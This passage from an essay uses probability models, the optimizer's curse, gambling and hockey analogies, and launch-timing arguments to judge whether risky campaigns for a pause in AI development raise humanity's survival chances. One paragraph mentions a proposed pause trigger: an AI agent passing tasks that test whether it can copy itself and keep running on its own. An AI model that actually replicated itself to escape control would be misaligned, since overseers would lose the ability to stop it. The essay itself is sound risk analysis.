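At the break-even credence, this person's overall p(doom) is about 87%, whereas for somebody with a single view the same intervention breaks even at 84.1%. Two people can therefore agree on p(doom) and on what the intervention does to Q, and still reach opposite verdicts. If both say 86%, the one with a single view gains 0.6 points from the intervention, while the one who arrived at 86% by mixing the two views loses 0.4. This can't happen with fixed rescue and harm rates, because the effect on survival is then linear in p, so only the average matters. In the threshold model the effect is curved, so we have to calculate it under each view and then average the results.

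A bleaker pessimistic view can weaken the case for the intervention. If p is 99.9% under that view instead of 96%, the intervention gains only 0.7 percentage points when the view is right, and the credence in the view needed to break even rises to about 97%.

### Private and adjusted estimates

How much credence each view deserves depends partly on what other informed people think. The 2023 commenter put p(doom) at 89% on their own judgment, and at 77% after adjusting for those people's opinions.

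Disagreement is a reason to adjust an estimate because it is evidence of error. If two people have studied the same arguments and one says 96% while the other says 20%, at least one of them has probably reasoned badly, and neither can assume it was the other. To keep 89% credence in their own view, the pessimist has to trust their own judgment about eight times as much as the optimist's. That may be justified if the optimist has never looked at the arguments, but it is much harder to justify if the optimist has worked on the problem for years.

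Adjusting an estimate according to how many people hold each view is unreliable, because ten people who took their opinion from the same essay provide little more evidence than one. Pooling estimates that people have already adjusted toward each other's can also cause a lot of double counting. Suppose an influential researcher privately puts p(doom) at 96%, and two colleagues each privately put it at 20%. The average private estimate is 45%. But if each colleague has already moved halfway toward the researcher's estimate, they report 58%, and the average of the three reported figures is 71%.

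Pessimists who lower p(doom) out of respect for the optimists also have reason to adjust their estimates of r and h for the intervention, because the optimists may know something about how campaigns fail.

### Not knowing how hard survival is

Dividing credence between two views is a crude way to represent uncertainty about how far away T is. We can instead give T a normal distribution, independent of Q. Humanity survives if Q minus T is positive, and the variance of that difference is the variance of Q plus the variance of T. The intervention can increase only the variance of Q.

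Suppose the standard deviation of T is twice that of Q, and an intervention doubles the spread of Q while lowering its average by half a standard deviation. In standard deviations of Q, the total spread rises from √(1 + 4) = 2.24 to √(4 + 4) = 2.83, or only 26%. The drop in the average is 0.5/2.24, or 0.22 of the old total spread. The break-even distance is therefore 0.22/0.26, or about 0.84, so p* is 80%. If T were known, p* would be 69%.

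More generally, let τ be the standard deviation of T divided by that of Q. Then

p* = Φ(a/[√(k² + τ²) − √(1 + τ²)]).

| Standard deviation of T, relative to that of Q | Break-even p(doom) when a = 0.5 and k = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 96% |

Someone who says that nobody has any idea how hard it will be to control superhuman AI is near the bottom of this table. For them, most of the uncertainty about survival comes from facts about AI that no campaign can change, so even a campaign that doubles the spread of Q hardly widens the range of outcomes, while the harm from lowering the average is just as large. People who are deeply uncertain about the problem and favor high-variance interventions therefore need a more favorable intervention, or a higher p(doom), to justify intervening than the basic model suggests.

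### The optimizer's curse

People choose a desperate plan by comparing several and putting forward the one that looks best, and a plan often looks best because somebody has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose several options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options, 1.16 with five, and 1.54 with ten. Choosing the highest estimate creates this bias even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

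*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, in any set of options, the one with the highest estimate is on average worth no more than its estimate. This option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero.

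The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. If three true values are 1 apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the best option wins 73% of the time. These figures reflect Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; the original paper put the overestimate at 0.22. The effect is also weaker when the estimates share the same errors. But if every plan on the list relies on the same mistake about how the public will react, the ranking may be right while all the plans are worse than they look.

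Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse makes estimates over-optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. Among equally uncertain options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But people considering desperate plans can also do nothing, which has zero effect by definition, so an inflated estimate can make a harmful plan look better than no plan.

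Suppose a group compares several plans that would each actually save 0.1% of the doomed worlds and ruin 2% of the surviving ones. The true p* is 95.2% for all of them. The group knows the harm rate but has to estimate the rescue rate, and its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). At a p(doom) of 89%, a plan needs a rescue rate of about 0.25% to break even.

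| Number of plans compared | Median of the highest estimated rescue rate | Chance that at least one plan seems worth carrying out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 64% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 97% |
| 30 | 2.5% | above 99.99% |

With ten plans, the group will typically find one that seems to raise the probability of survival by about 0.8 percentage points but would actually lower it by 0.13. If the group also had to estimate the harm rates, it would favor plans whose harms it had overlooked, and the error would be even larger.

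Better-understood projects are overestimated less, which puts them at a disadvantage against speculative ones. Suppose ten speculative plans are worth nothing and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 4. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 6 on average, so it will usually look better than a well-understood project that is really worth 3.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth, giving the new estimate less weight the noisier it is. Suppose the group first expected plans of this kind to have a rescue rate of around 0.1%, then estimated a rate of 1.1% for one plan. If true rescue rates typically vary by a factor of two, the group should now expect a rate of about 0.18%, and the plan fails at a p(doom) of 89%. If they vary by a factor of five, it should expect 0.63%, and the plan passes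 at the same p(doom). When the prior is right, this adjustment removes the optimizer's curse no matter how many plans the group has compared.

Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior. A charity that distributes malaria nets can base a prior on the results of earlier programs, but plans to stop an AI catastrophe have no such record. As the example shows, the verdict may then depend on a guess about how much such plans differ.

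### Numbers for good and bad effects

Even the sign of ordinary work on AI safety is open to question. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, released a model for comparing charitable projects, including projects to reduce existential risk. For a very large project on AI misalignment, the default settings gave a 97.3% chance of no effect. If the project did have an effect, there was a 70% chance that it was good and a 30% chance that it was bad. That makes a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk and a 0.8% chance of raising it. (These aren't rescue and harm rates, since the project might change the risk only slightly.)

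With these chances, the bad effects would have to be more than 2.3 times as large as the good ones for the project to do harm on average. Under the defaults, they were only 30% as large. But Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has said he tends to think the odds of doing good are worse than 51 to 49. If good and bad effects are equally large, going from 70–30 to 51–49 cuts the expected benefit by a factor of 20.

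The default settings deserve little weight. Derek Shiller, who wrote Rethink Priorities' account of the model, told a commenter to put "very little trust" in them. The team had meant them to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion but couldn't agree on the values. Another commenter thought that more than $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. Shiller answered that any amount of money may fail to solve the technical problem if it is hard enough, and that the money probably isn't needed if the problem is easy.

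Rethink Priorities also found that the sign of the expected value was unstable. The model draws random values for its inputs 150,000 times and averages the results. When it allowed for a long future, the average was positive in some runs and negative in others. At the default settings, only about 4,000 of the draws include any effect. If one in a thousand of those involves a future vast enough to dominate the average, about four draws determine the sign. The average stabilized after billions of draws, so more computing time solves this part of the problem.

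However, drawing more samples can't correct a badly built model. Rethink Priorities' calculation leaves out the possibility that it contains the wrong factors, and it treats its inputs as independent. Nobody knows whether projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would otherwise have spread quickly through space, but if they are, their expected value could be massively negative, according to the account of the calculation.

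*Quotes*, a forum post that collects remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to tell whether the net effect is good or bad without making an arbitrary decision. It also asks whether people have allowed for drawbacks they haven't discovered yet. The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is a precedent for such drawbacks. Concern about AI safety helped bring it about, and many people who share that concern now think the companies have made the danger more urgent.

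That is a good reason to distrust confident claims about whether an intervention helps or harms, but a less clear reason to do nothing. Undiscovered effects can be good as well as bad, and a person who refuses to estimate them still has to choose whether to intervene. The possibility of such effects counts most against interventions whose estimated net benefit is small. If a campaign seems to raise the probability of survival by a tenth of a percentage point, one overlooked harm could make it harmful overall.

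### A claimed rescue rate of 1%

By one rule of thumb, most real-world probabilities could be off by about a percentage point. That hardly matters for a probability of 60%, but a claimed rescue rate of 1% could really be anything from zero to 2%. If the campaign's harm rate is 10%, its p* could then be anywhere from 83.3% to 100%. At a p(doom) of 89%, the campaign might raise the probability of survival by up to 0.7 points or lower it by up to 1.1 points.

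If errors of the same size are equally likely in both directions, the average rescue rate is still 1%. The campaign still lowers the probability of survival by 0.2 percentage points on average, because its effect on survival is linear in the rescue rate, r. Such errors are a reason to look for more evidence before acting, but they don't change what someone should do if they have to decide now.

The errors probably aren't symmetrical. The optimizer's curse is one reason, and *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) gives another. People's errors may be roughly symmetrical in log-odds rather than in probability, which means they are about as likely to overestimate a small probability by a factor of ten as to underestimate it by the same factor. If so, they will overstate small probabilities on average. For example, if the true rescue rate is 1%, estimates of 10% and 0.1% are equally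 likely, and they average about 5%.

But a small estimate can also be too low. In one of Russell's examples, a person faces either a fairly small or an extremely small probability and can't tell which. For rescue rates, suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, and the person's estimates are no better than guesses. The expected rate is then 0.505% whatever they guess, so they should roughly halve an estimate of 1% and multiply an estimate of 0.01% by about 50.

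Correcting for error can raise an estimate that already looks too high. Russell imagines someone who starts out expecting a probability of about 10^−16, give or take two orders of magnitude, and whose estimates are typically off by three orders of magnitude. Russell concludes that this person should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, but that appears to be a miscalculation. On the stated assumptions, the expected probability is about 2.6 times the estimate. The true probability has only about a 5% chance of being above 10^−12, but it could be far enough above to raise the average. Great uncertainty about a rescue rate is therefore not automatically a reason to lower the estimate.

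Treating every rate below 1% as zero would also be a mistake. An intervention with a rescue rate of 0.5% and a harm rate of 0.1% has a p* of 16.7%, and at a p(doom) of 89% it raises the probability of survival by 0.4 percentage points. Rounding both rates down to zero would make it appear to have no effect, and rounding down only the rescue rate would make it appear harmful.

Doubts about the model behind a small probability also don't reduce that probability to zero. If a person gives 10% credence to a view on which a campaign's rescue rate is 5%, and is sure that the rate is zero otherwise, the overall rescue rate is 0.5%, which already includes the 90% chance that the campaign can't work. But the same reasoning applies to harm. A 10% credence that the campaign would ruin half of the worlds that would otherwise survive gives a harm rate of at least 5%. At a p(doom) of 89%, the expected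 harm then outweighs the expected benefit.

### What could support a rescue rate

No experiment can measure r directly, but an advocate can break it into steps that have some evidence behind them. For a campaign to ban dangerous AI development, the advocate might estimate a 20% chance of building strong public pressure, a 25% chance that the pressure produces a ban, a 40% chance that the ban holds, and a 50% chance that holding it prevents doom. Multiplying these gives 1%. If each figure is too high by a factor of 1.5, the true rate is about 0.2%, so four errors that are each easy to overlook produce an overestimate by a factor of five.

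Earlier campaigns provide some evidence about the chance of building pressure and turning it into law, and arms-control treaties provide some about whether a ban would hold. The evidence is much weaker for the last step, which depends on how AI would cause a catastrophe and what people would do with the extra time. Every figure also has to be the probability *in worlds that would otherwise end in doom*. Governments in those worlds may be less competent than usual, so success rates from history could be too high. But success at one step may make later steps more likely, since a country that has passed a strict ban is probably more willing than most to enforce it.

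It would also help if people who had no part in choosing the plan made the estimates, and if campaigners wrote down their predictions beforehand. A record of how those predictions turned out would show how large the errors usually are. In the example with ten plans, where true rescue rates varied by a factor of two, an estimate of 1.1% led the group to expect a true rate of about 0.18%. If its past estimates had typically been wrong by a factor of two instead of five, the same estimate would have led it to expect 0.37%, enough for the plan to pass at a p(doom) of 89%.

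## Better alternatives and the right moment to gamble

Even an intervention reliably estimated to be better than nothing may be the wrong choice. In the 2023 exchange, the commenter said they would see less reason for public advocacy if people close to the US government expected lawmakers to take ambitious measures soon enough. The researcher called this the wrong criterion and said advocacy should be judged by whether it is more likely to succeed than other strategies. Money, talent and politicians' attention are limited, so choosing one strategy often means giving up another.

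Suppose the best alternative has a rescue rate of r′ and a harm rate of h′, both lower than the intervention's own r and h. The intervention is then the better choice only if p(doom) is above

p* = (h − h′)/[(h − h′) + (r − r′)].

The campaign with a rescue rate of 1% and a harm rate of 10% has a p* of 90.9% when the alternative is to do nothing. If the alternative is a project that saves 0.5% of the doomed worlds and ruins none, p* rises to 95.2%. If that project saves 1% of the doomed worlds, the campaign is worse at every p(doom) below 100%.

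### Gambles that don't lower the average

In the threshold model, if two options have the same spread, the one with the higher average gives the better chance of survival however likely doom is. If their spreads differ, let a₁ and k₁ describe the option with the wider spread and a₂ and k₂ the other, with a₂ negative if that option raises the average. The wider option is better when

d > (k₂a₁ − k₁a₂)/(k₁ − k₂).

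The table applies this to the intervention that lowers the average of Q by half a standard deviation and multiplies its spread by 1.5. At the commenter's private p(doom) of 89%, that intervention gives a 12.5% chance of survival.

| Best alternative | Survival with the alternative, at a p(doom) of 89% | p(doom) above which the desperate measure is better |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 11% | 84.1% |
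| Raise the average by 0.1 standard deviations | 13.0% | 90.3% |
| Raise the average by 0.25 | 16.4% | 96.0% |
| Raise the average by 0.5 | 23.4% | 99.4% |
| Keep the average, multiply the spread by 1.1 | 13.2% | 91.5% |
| Keep the average, multiply the spread by 1.25 | 16.3% | 99.4% |

Every alternative except doing nothing beats the desperate measure at 89%, including one that adds only a fifth as much spread.

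Sometimes people can do both. But if they first raise the average by 0.25 standard deviations, the threshold is closer, so the desperate measure is less useful. It then helps only if p(doom) was above 89.4% to begin with.

Under the energy-budget rule, widening the spread of outcomes without lowering the average helps whenever p(doom) is above 50%, so a pessimist should look for such options before considering harmful ones. One reader of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* suggested paying the world's best mathematicians and engineers as much as sports stars to spend a year on AI safety. Most of them might achieve nothing, but one might find something important, and failure would mainly cost money.

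### Opposite gambles from the same pessimism

A high p(doom) can make a wider spread of outcomes valuable, but it doesn't determine which gamble to take. The researcher told the commenter that someone whose main fear was competition might want the few leading companies to race ahead as fast and as secretly as they can. That person should be much *more* opposed to public advocacy and probably to any pause.

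A secret race and a public campaign to stop AI are nearly opposite policies, yet both could have an a of 0.5 and a k of 1.5. To choose between them, a pessimist needs to know what is likely to cause the catastrophe. Suppose a race would save 6% of the worlds that competition would otherwise doom, a pause would save 4% of the worlds that technical failure would otherwise doom, and neither would help with the other problem. If the two policies have the same harm rate, the race is better when competition accounts for more than 40% of the doomed worlds. Two people with a p(doom) of 89% could therefore work against each other because they disagree about how likely each cause is.

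The commenter thought the best hope lay between the two extremes, with most research on large models shutting down while one extremely safety-conscious organization continued with a large lead. That would reduce the number of competitors without a race, but somebody would still have to bring it about.

### Playing to one's outs

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* advises pessimists to play to their outs, as a losing card player plays for the cards that could still win the game, but adds that they must find a real out first. Most of the work may therefore be searching for promising research or policies. If they see no outs, they should keep looking rather than settle for the nearest thing to one.

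The post also warns against "comfortable improbabilities", which are unlikely assumptions that people adopt because they make a plan seem workable. It distinguishes these from assumptions that any successful plan would need. If survival requires both a technical method for controlling AI and an agreement among governments to use it, a researcher can reasonably work on the method even if the agreement is unlikely. But a plan that needs a particular politician to win an election relies on luck that other plans may not require.

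Nobody knows all of humanity's outs. One commenter on the post pointed out that a player's outs may include the next few turns being less devastating than they look. If so, ordinary careful play is usually better than a plan that depends on one rare card.

For example, suppose the ways to survive that a pessimist can list give only a 1% chance of survival, and a gamble would raise this to 4%. But if the situation is less bad than it looks, careful work gives a 60% chance and the gamble lowers it to 20%. The gamble adds 3 percentage points in the first case and subtracts 40 in the second, so it is worth taking only if the chance that the situation is less bad than it looks is below 7%. A pessimist who counts only the ways to survive they can list is treating that chance as zero.

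The post's author replied that they didn't know of any outs and were working on things that an out might require. Another commenter compared this to tidying a program's code when you don't know where the bugs are. The approach makes sense for people who can't tell which out will appear, because the same preparation may help with several.

### Bold play

The best-known mathematical result in favor of large gambles concerns a gambler who has 10 units of money, needs 100, and can only make even-money bets that win 45% of the time. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy gives a better chance of reaching 100 than *bold play*, which means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* sets out the proof and the formulas.

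Let F(x) be the chance of reaching 100 from x under bold play. The gambler has to win three times in a row to get from 10 to 80, so F(10) = 0.45³ × F(80). At 80 the gambler stakes 20. A win reaches the target, and a loss leaves 60. The next stake is 40, which either reaches the target or leaves 20. Therefore

F(80) = 0.45 + 0.55 × [0.45 + 0.55 × F(20)],

and F(20) = 0.45² × F(80). Solving these gives an F(80) of 74.3% and an F(10) of 6.8%.

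If the gambler stakes one unit at a time instead, the chance of success is

[(0.55/0.45)^10 − 1]/[(0.55/0.45)^100 − 1],

or about 1 in 80 million. The advantage of bold play disappears when the bets are fair and reverses when they are favorable.

| Stake | 45% chance of winning each bet | 50% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit each time | 1 in 80 million | 10% | 86.6% |
| 10 units each time | 3.5% | 10% | 21.0% |
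| Bold play | 6.8% | 10% | 14.1% |

Bold play works because it involves staking less in total at unfavorable odds. With a 45% chance of winning each bet, the gambler loses an average of 0.1 units for every unit staked. The cautious gambler stakes about 100 units before the game ends and so loses almost all 10 units on average. The bold gambler stakes only about 32 and loses 3.2 on average.

The case for one large gamble is therefore much weaker if ordinary AI safety work is making progress and has time to continue, as in the log-odds comparison of steady projects and gambles.

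Bold play is also not the only optimal strategy. A gambler with 40 units who stakes 10, aiming to reach 50 and then stake everything, has the same 33.4% chance of success as one who stakes all 40. Even when the odds are bad, people can sometimes keep a reserve without lowering their chance of success.

Schweinsberg (2004) reports in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that bold play remains optimal if the target grows by a fixed percentage with every bet, but may not be if the odds depend on how much money the gambler has or if there is a maximum stake. Suppose the maximum is 30, and the gambler has 49 and needs 100. Losing a stake of 30 leaves 19, which three wins can raise only to 98, whereas losing a stake of 29 leaves 20, which three wins can raise to 100. If wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is better. Political campaigns have similar limits, since no group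 can stake all of humanity's prospects on one attempt, and a failed attempt may worsen the odds of the next.

### When to replace the goalkeeper

Ice hockey better shows *when* to gamble, because a team can play normally for most of the game and switch near the end. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) uses data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season to calculate when a trailing team should replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. In normal play, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Without its goalkeeper, the trailing team's chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%.

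At these rates, a team that is one goal down with a minute left has a 10% chance of scoring next before time runs out if it makes the switch, compared with 4% if it doesn't. The opponent's chance of scoring next also rises, from 4% to 22%, but a team that is already losing this late is hardly worse off if it concedes another goal.

With a lot of time left, however, somebody will probably score anyway, so it matters most who scores first. The trailing team gets the next goal half the time in normal play, but only 31% of the time without its goalkeeper. Asness and Brown work backward from the end of the game in ten-second steps, comparing the value of switching now with the value of waiting. A team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left, a team two down with 13 minutes left, and a team three down with 23 minutes and 40 seconds left, before the second of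 the three periods is over. Coaches usually wait until the last minute or so when one goal down, and they never switch as early as the model recommends when two down.

A team that followed the model would gain about four more points in the standings over an 82-game season than a team that never made the switch. In the season Asness and Brown studied, four more points would have put two additional teams into the playoffs.

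The best time depends on the scoring rates. An earlier draft gave 5:40 instead of 6:10 because of a data error. If the chance of scoring with the extra attacker were 25% lower, the best time would be about four minutes before the end, and the chance would have to be 60% lower to justify waiting until the last minute. The times recommended in other studies range from about one and a half minutes to more than eight minutes before the end, partly because the studies use different data and account for factors such as where the puck is. All are earlier than coaches usually switch.

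Asness and Brown suggest that coaches wait because their reputations depend on looking competent, and people blame them more for a bold move that fails than for a quiet defeat. Officials who could restrict AI may have similar incentives. Activists who already expect disaster may have the opposite incentives, because their friends might admire bold action even when it is premature.

### Unknown deadlines and irreversible moves

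The gambler and the hockey coach both know the odds and play for a fixed prize, and the coach also knows exactly when the game will end. Asness and Brown had data from 2,206 minutes of play in which one team had removed its goalkeeper, but there is no such record for AI.

An unknown deadline can be a reason to gamble earlier. Suppose a hockey game had the same small probability of ending in every ten seconds. With Asness and Brown's scoring rates, a team that is one goal down should remove its goalkeeper immediately if the average time remaining is less than about 23 minutes, because the game may end before the team gets another chance. If it doesn't, there may still be plenty of time to recover from conceding a goal.

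That calculation assumes that the coach can reverse the decision by putting the goalkeeper back on the ice as soon as the team draws level. If a team that is two down scores once with ten minutes left, under the model it should also bring the goalkeeper back, then remove him again with 6:10 left. Reversing a mass campaign is much harder. Its organizers can stop holding rallies, but they can't make voters and politicians forget which side they took. An uncertain deadline is therefore a much weaker reason to rush into a gamble that nobody can undo.

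A substitution also takes only seconds, while a treaty may take years, so the right time to start depends on when the measure would take effect. If governments would need six years to agree on a ban and enforce it, a campaign that starts five years before the danger arrives is too late.

### The value of waiting

Waiting is useful when people expect to learn something that could change their decision. Suppose an intervention is equally likely to raise the probability of survival by 6 percentage points or to lower it by 4, depending on how the public would react. Making it now gains 1 point on average. If a year of small trials would reveal the answer, people could go ahead only in the good case, for an average gain of 3 points. Let w be the chance that the opportunity disappears during that year. Waiting is better when

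3 × (1 − w) > 1,

which means that w must be below two-thirds. If the trials would reveal nothing, waiting gains only 1 − w points, and people should act now.

Someone who expects superhuman AI in 20 years will usually have a small w and a lot still to learn. If they expect it next year instead, w may be close to 1, and keeping options open is then worth almost nothing. But even people with short timelines should reject the intervention, rather than postpone it, if it lowers the probability of survival on average and no useful information will arrive in time.

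Short timelines can also weaken the alternatives. In 2023 the researcher thought ambitious measures were very achievable within about five years without a public campaign. By the researcher's guess at the commenter's timelines, that would be soon enough in about half of the possible worlds. Suppose quiet policy work would save 3% of the doomed worlds if it always finished in time, and would ruin none. Suppose a faster public campaign would save 2% of the doomed worlds but ruin 10% of the worlds that would otherwise survive. The campaign is then never the better choice if policy work always finishes in time. If policy work finishes in time in half of the doomed worlds, its rescue rate falls to 1.5% and the campaign's p* is 95.2%. If it finishes in time in only a quarter, p* is 88.9%, just below the commenter's private estimate. These figures assume that the campaign itself is fast enough,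 which its supporters would have to show.

### Waiting to build superhuman AI

Building superhuman AI is also a gamble that people can postpone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it if it avoids catastrophe. Building it immediately is then better for them than never building it, as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. A person with an 89% p(doom) could therefore favor launching now over a permanent ban.

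But people can also launch later, when the risk may be lower. Suppose that 2.5% of people die each year, that the risk of catastrophe from a launch is now 90%, and that safety research reduces it by a fixed percentage every year. A typical person then has the best chance of living to see a safe launch if it happens when the risk has dropped to m/(m + g), where m is the death rate and g is the rate at which the risk falls. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is about 5 years. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is about 15 years, and at 1% a year, about 23. At 0.1% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile, because the chance of dying in the meantime outweighs the reduction in risk. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his more detailed model, where both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch. Anyone who also counts future generations should be willing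 to wait much longer.

Delay also has drawbacks for future generations. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that because a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and to raise it if not. A high p(doom) estimate for AI is therefore a reason to delay, provided that people use the time well.

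In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how much a delay might achieve. He uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, with three-quarters of that risk in the last three months. A 12-month pause at the start therefore carries a risk of less than 2% while it lasts. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that such a pause reduces the total risk to 40%. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so a longer pause could give it the lead.

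Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive as Gan assumes, and the risk at full speed is still 75%, the same pause reduces the risk only to 57%. If it produces nothing, the pause raises the risk slightly, to about 76%, because existing systems remain dangerous for an extra year.

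## A worked case: public pressure for a pause in AI development

The 2023 dispute over public pressure was about what kind of pause to aim for and whether a public campaign would help bring it about. The answers to both questions affect the rescue and harm rates, and some evidence has emerged since then.

### Conditional and unconditional pauses

The researcher's proposal was a conditional pause, in which developers would stop once tests revealed dangerous abilities and resume only when they showed that they could prevent the harm. One trigger the researcher discussed was an AI agent passing 10 of the 12 tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and keep running on its own. An unconditional pause applies whatever the tests show. A typical proposal in 2023 was to ban anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Regulators would have to tighten that limit every year, because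 better algorithms and cheaper hardware were cutting the cost of a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year.

The researcher preferred a conditional pause partly because it would start later, when safety researchers could study more powerful models. It might also last longer, since more capable systems would give people clearer evidence of danger and more will to stop. It should be easier to win because developers wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing, and most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system. The researcher conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain, harder to cheat on and less likely to start too late.

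The commenter worried that a pause triggered by tests would start too late, because they expected AI's abilities to grow very fast near the end. Once a system failed the tests, better algorithms might soon let someone else reach the same level with less computing power. The commenter wanted a wide safety margin, and asked why a test with a proper margin wouldn't have triggered a pause already. The researcher replied that better algorithms would undermine a fixed limit too, and that regulators could set the trigger early and keep testing the strongest models during the pause.

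The models can represent this disagreement. A conditional pause does little in worlds where AI never becomes dangerous enough to fail the tests, so its harm rate is probably lower. Suppose an unconditional pause would save 3% of the doomed worlds and ruin 6% of the surviving ones, while a conditional pause would save 3% and ruin 1%. The break-even p(doom) is then 66.7% for the unconditional pause and 25% for the conditional one, and the conditional pause is better at every p(doom) below 100%. But if the tests come too late in half of the doomed worlds that a conditional pause would otherwise save, its rescue rate falls to 1.5%, and the unconditional pause is better above a p(doom) of 76.9%. The commenter would be almost indifferent at 77% and would prefer the unconditional pause at 89%.

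Another reader doubted that the will to pause would grow with time, because pausing would look more expensive as AI became more valuable. The researcher guessed that fear would outweigh concern about lost growth, as it had in the COVID lockdowns, but was more worried that governments would start to see powerful AI as essential to national security.

### How pressure could affect the average and the spread

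The researcher named one advantage of public pressure and called it huge. Companies, governments and scientists would have more will to act, so they would all do more. The researcher also named five ways a campaign could do harm.

One concern was the loss of nuance. A public message has room for about five words, so the researcher expected the public to demand an unconditional pause even if the organizers wanted a conditional one.

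The researcher's main objection was that companies would work on appearances. The researcher believed that the best work on making AI safe happens inside the leading companies and is technical and hard to explain. Under public pressure, safety teams might get money and computing power only for projects that make good announcements. Companies might relabel other popular teams as safety teams, and staff might censor themselves for fear that a colleague would leak an unpopular opinion. The researcher thought this was reason enough to oppose a campaign. One commenter disputed that the best work happens inside the companies, having found that the most talented safety researchers tended to work outside them. The pessimistic commenter thought that researchers already face bad incentives, and that people who can't resist them are a lost cause with or without a campaign.

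Governments might also choose measures because they look good, as they did when they banned plastic straws. The issue might become controversial, which could leave governments unable to act at all, because politicians often agree more easily on matters that voters aren't watching.

The researcher didn't say which of these effects would change the average of Q and which would change its spread. One plausible way to sort them follows.

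| Effect of public pressure | Average of Q | Spread of Q |
|---|---|---|
| More will to act | Higher | Wider, mostly upward |
| Loss of nuance | Lower | Little change |
| Companies work on appearances | Lower | Narrower, because the best technical results disappear |
| Governments work on appearances | Lower | Little change |
| Controversy | Lower | Wider, because more depends on who wins elections |
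| Deadlock | Lower | Narrower |

Deadlock is the worst of these for a pessimist, because it pulls every outcome toward what happens when governments do nothing. If a campaign reduced the spread by 10%, someone with a p(doom) of 89% should support it only if it also raised the average by more than 0.12 standard deviations. The researcher also expected most campaigns to fail, because it is hard to reach enough people to create real pressure. A campaign that fails this way hardly changes the spread or the average.

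The commenter had argued that ambitious measures probably need some public pressure. One advocate also pointed to earlier movements in which activists built up pressure and moderates used it to negotiate. The researcher accepted that this had worked, but only where it was fairly clear which policy people should want. Another advocate wanted a global stop with no end date and cited the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as precedents. This advocate thought a taboo could provide much of the enforcement, as it does for human cloning.

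Most of these arguments are about the average effect of public pressure. Only the hope for a complete ban depends on how widely the effects could vary. If good measures pass because of pressure, then advocacy improves the expected safety effort, and its supporters don't need to appeal to desperation.

### Five safer years for people now alive

The commenter gives a numerical example of accepting a lower chance of survival in exchange for more time. Without a campaign, the risk of doom is 55% over the next five years and 82% over about a decade. A successful campaign wins a pause that removes all risk for five years, but its side effects raise the eventual risk to 89%.

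The researcher turned this into years of life, assuming that people have 40 years left on average. The pause delays a 55% chance of doom by five years, which is worth

0.55 × 5 = 2.75 years

to each person. The additional 7% chance of doom comes about ten years from now, when people would have had 30 years left, so it costs

0.07 × 30 = 2.1 years.

The pause therefore gives each person a net gain of 0.65 years, or about eight months.

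As the researcher noted, this assumes that the campaign succeeds. A campaign could be strong enough to do the damage but too weak to win an effective pause. If the 2.1 years are lost whether or not a pause follows, and the probability of a pause is s, the campaign breaks even when 2.75s = 2.1, or s is about 76%. If a failed campaign does only half the damage, s must be at least 62%. The researcher thought that a damaging failure might be more likely than success. Even if the two were equally likely, people now alive would lose about 0.7 years each on average if failure did the full damage.

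The result also depends on how soon the danger arrives. Even with a guaranteed pause, the risk over the next five years has to exceed 42% for the gain to outweigh the loss. Someone who puts that risk at 20% should expect the campaign to make people now alive lose about a year of life each.

A third assumption is that survivors live ordinary lifespans. If a safe superintelligence would let them live another 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom used, a 7% higher chance of doom reduces each person's expected lifespan by 98 years. The loss exceeds the gain whenever survivors would live more than about another 39 years. The commenter had anticipated this objection and thought many people care more about life as they know it than about a chance of living for centuries.

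Counting future generations reverses the conclusion much sooner. 8 billion people gain 0.65 years each, or 5.2 billion years in total, while humanity's chance of survival drops by 7 percentage points. The loss outweighs the gain if survival would lead to more than about 74 billion years of life (5.2 billion / 0.07) for people not yet born. That is about a billion lives of ordinary length, which humanity would produce in less than a decade at present birth rates. On this view, even a campaign that was certain to win a pause would be a mistake.

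The researcher doubted that the public would accept a reduction in risk in 2028 that raised the risk in 2033 by more. The commenter thought many people would, and suggested a bargain in which those who care most about the long-term future get concessions, such as an exemption for useful safety research.

### More will to act, from several causes

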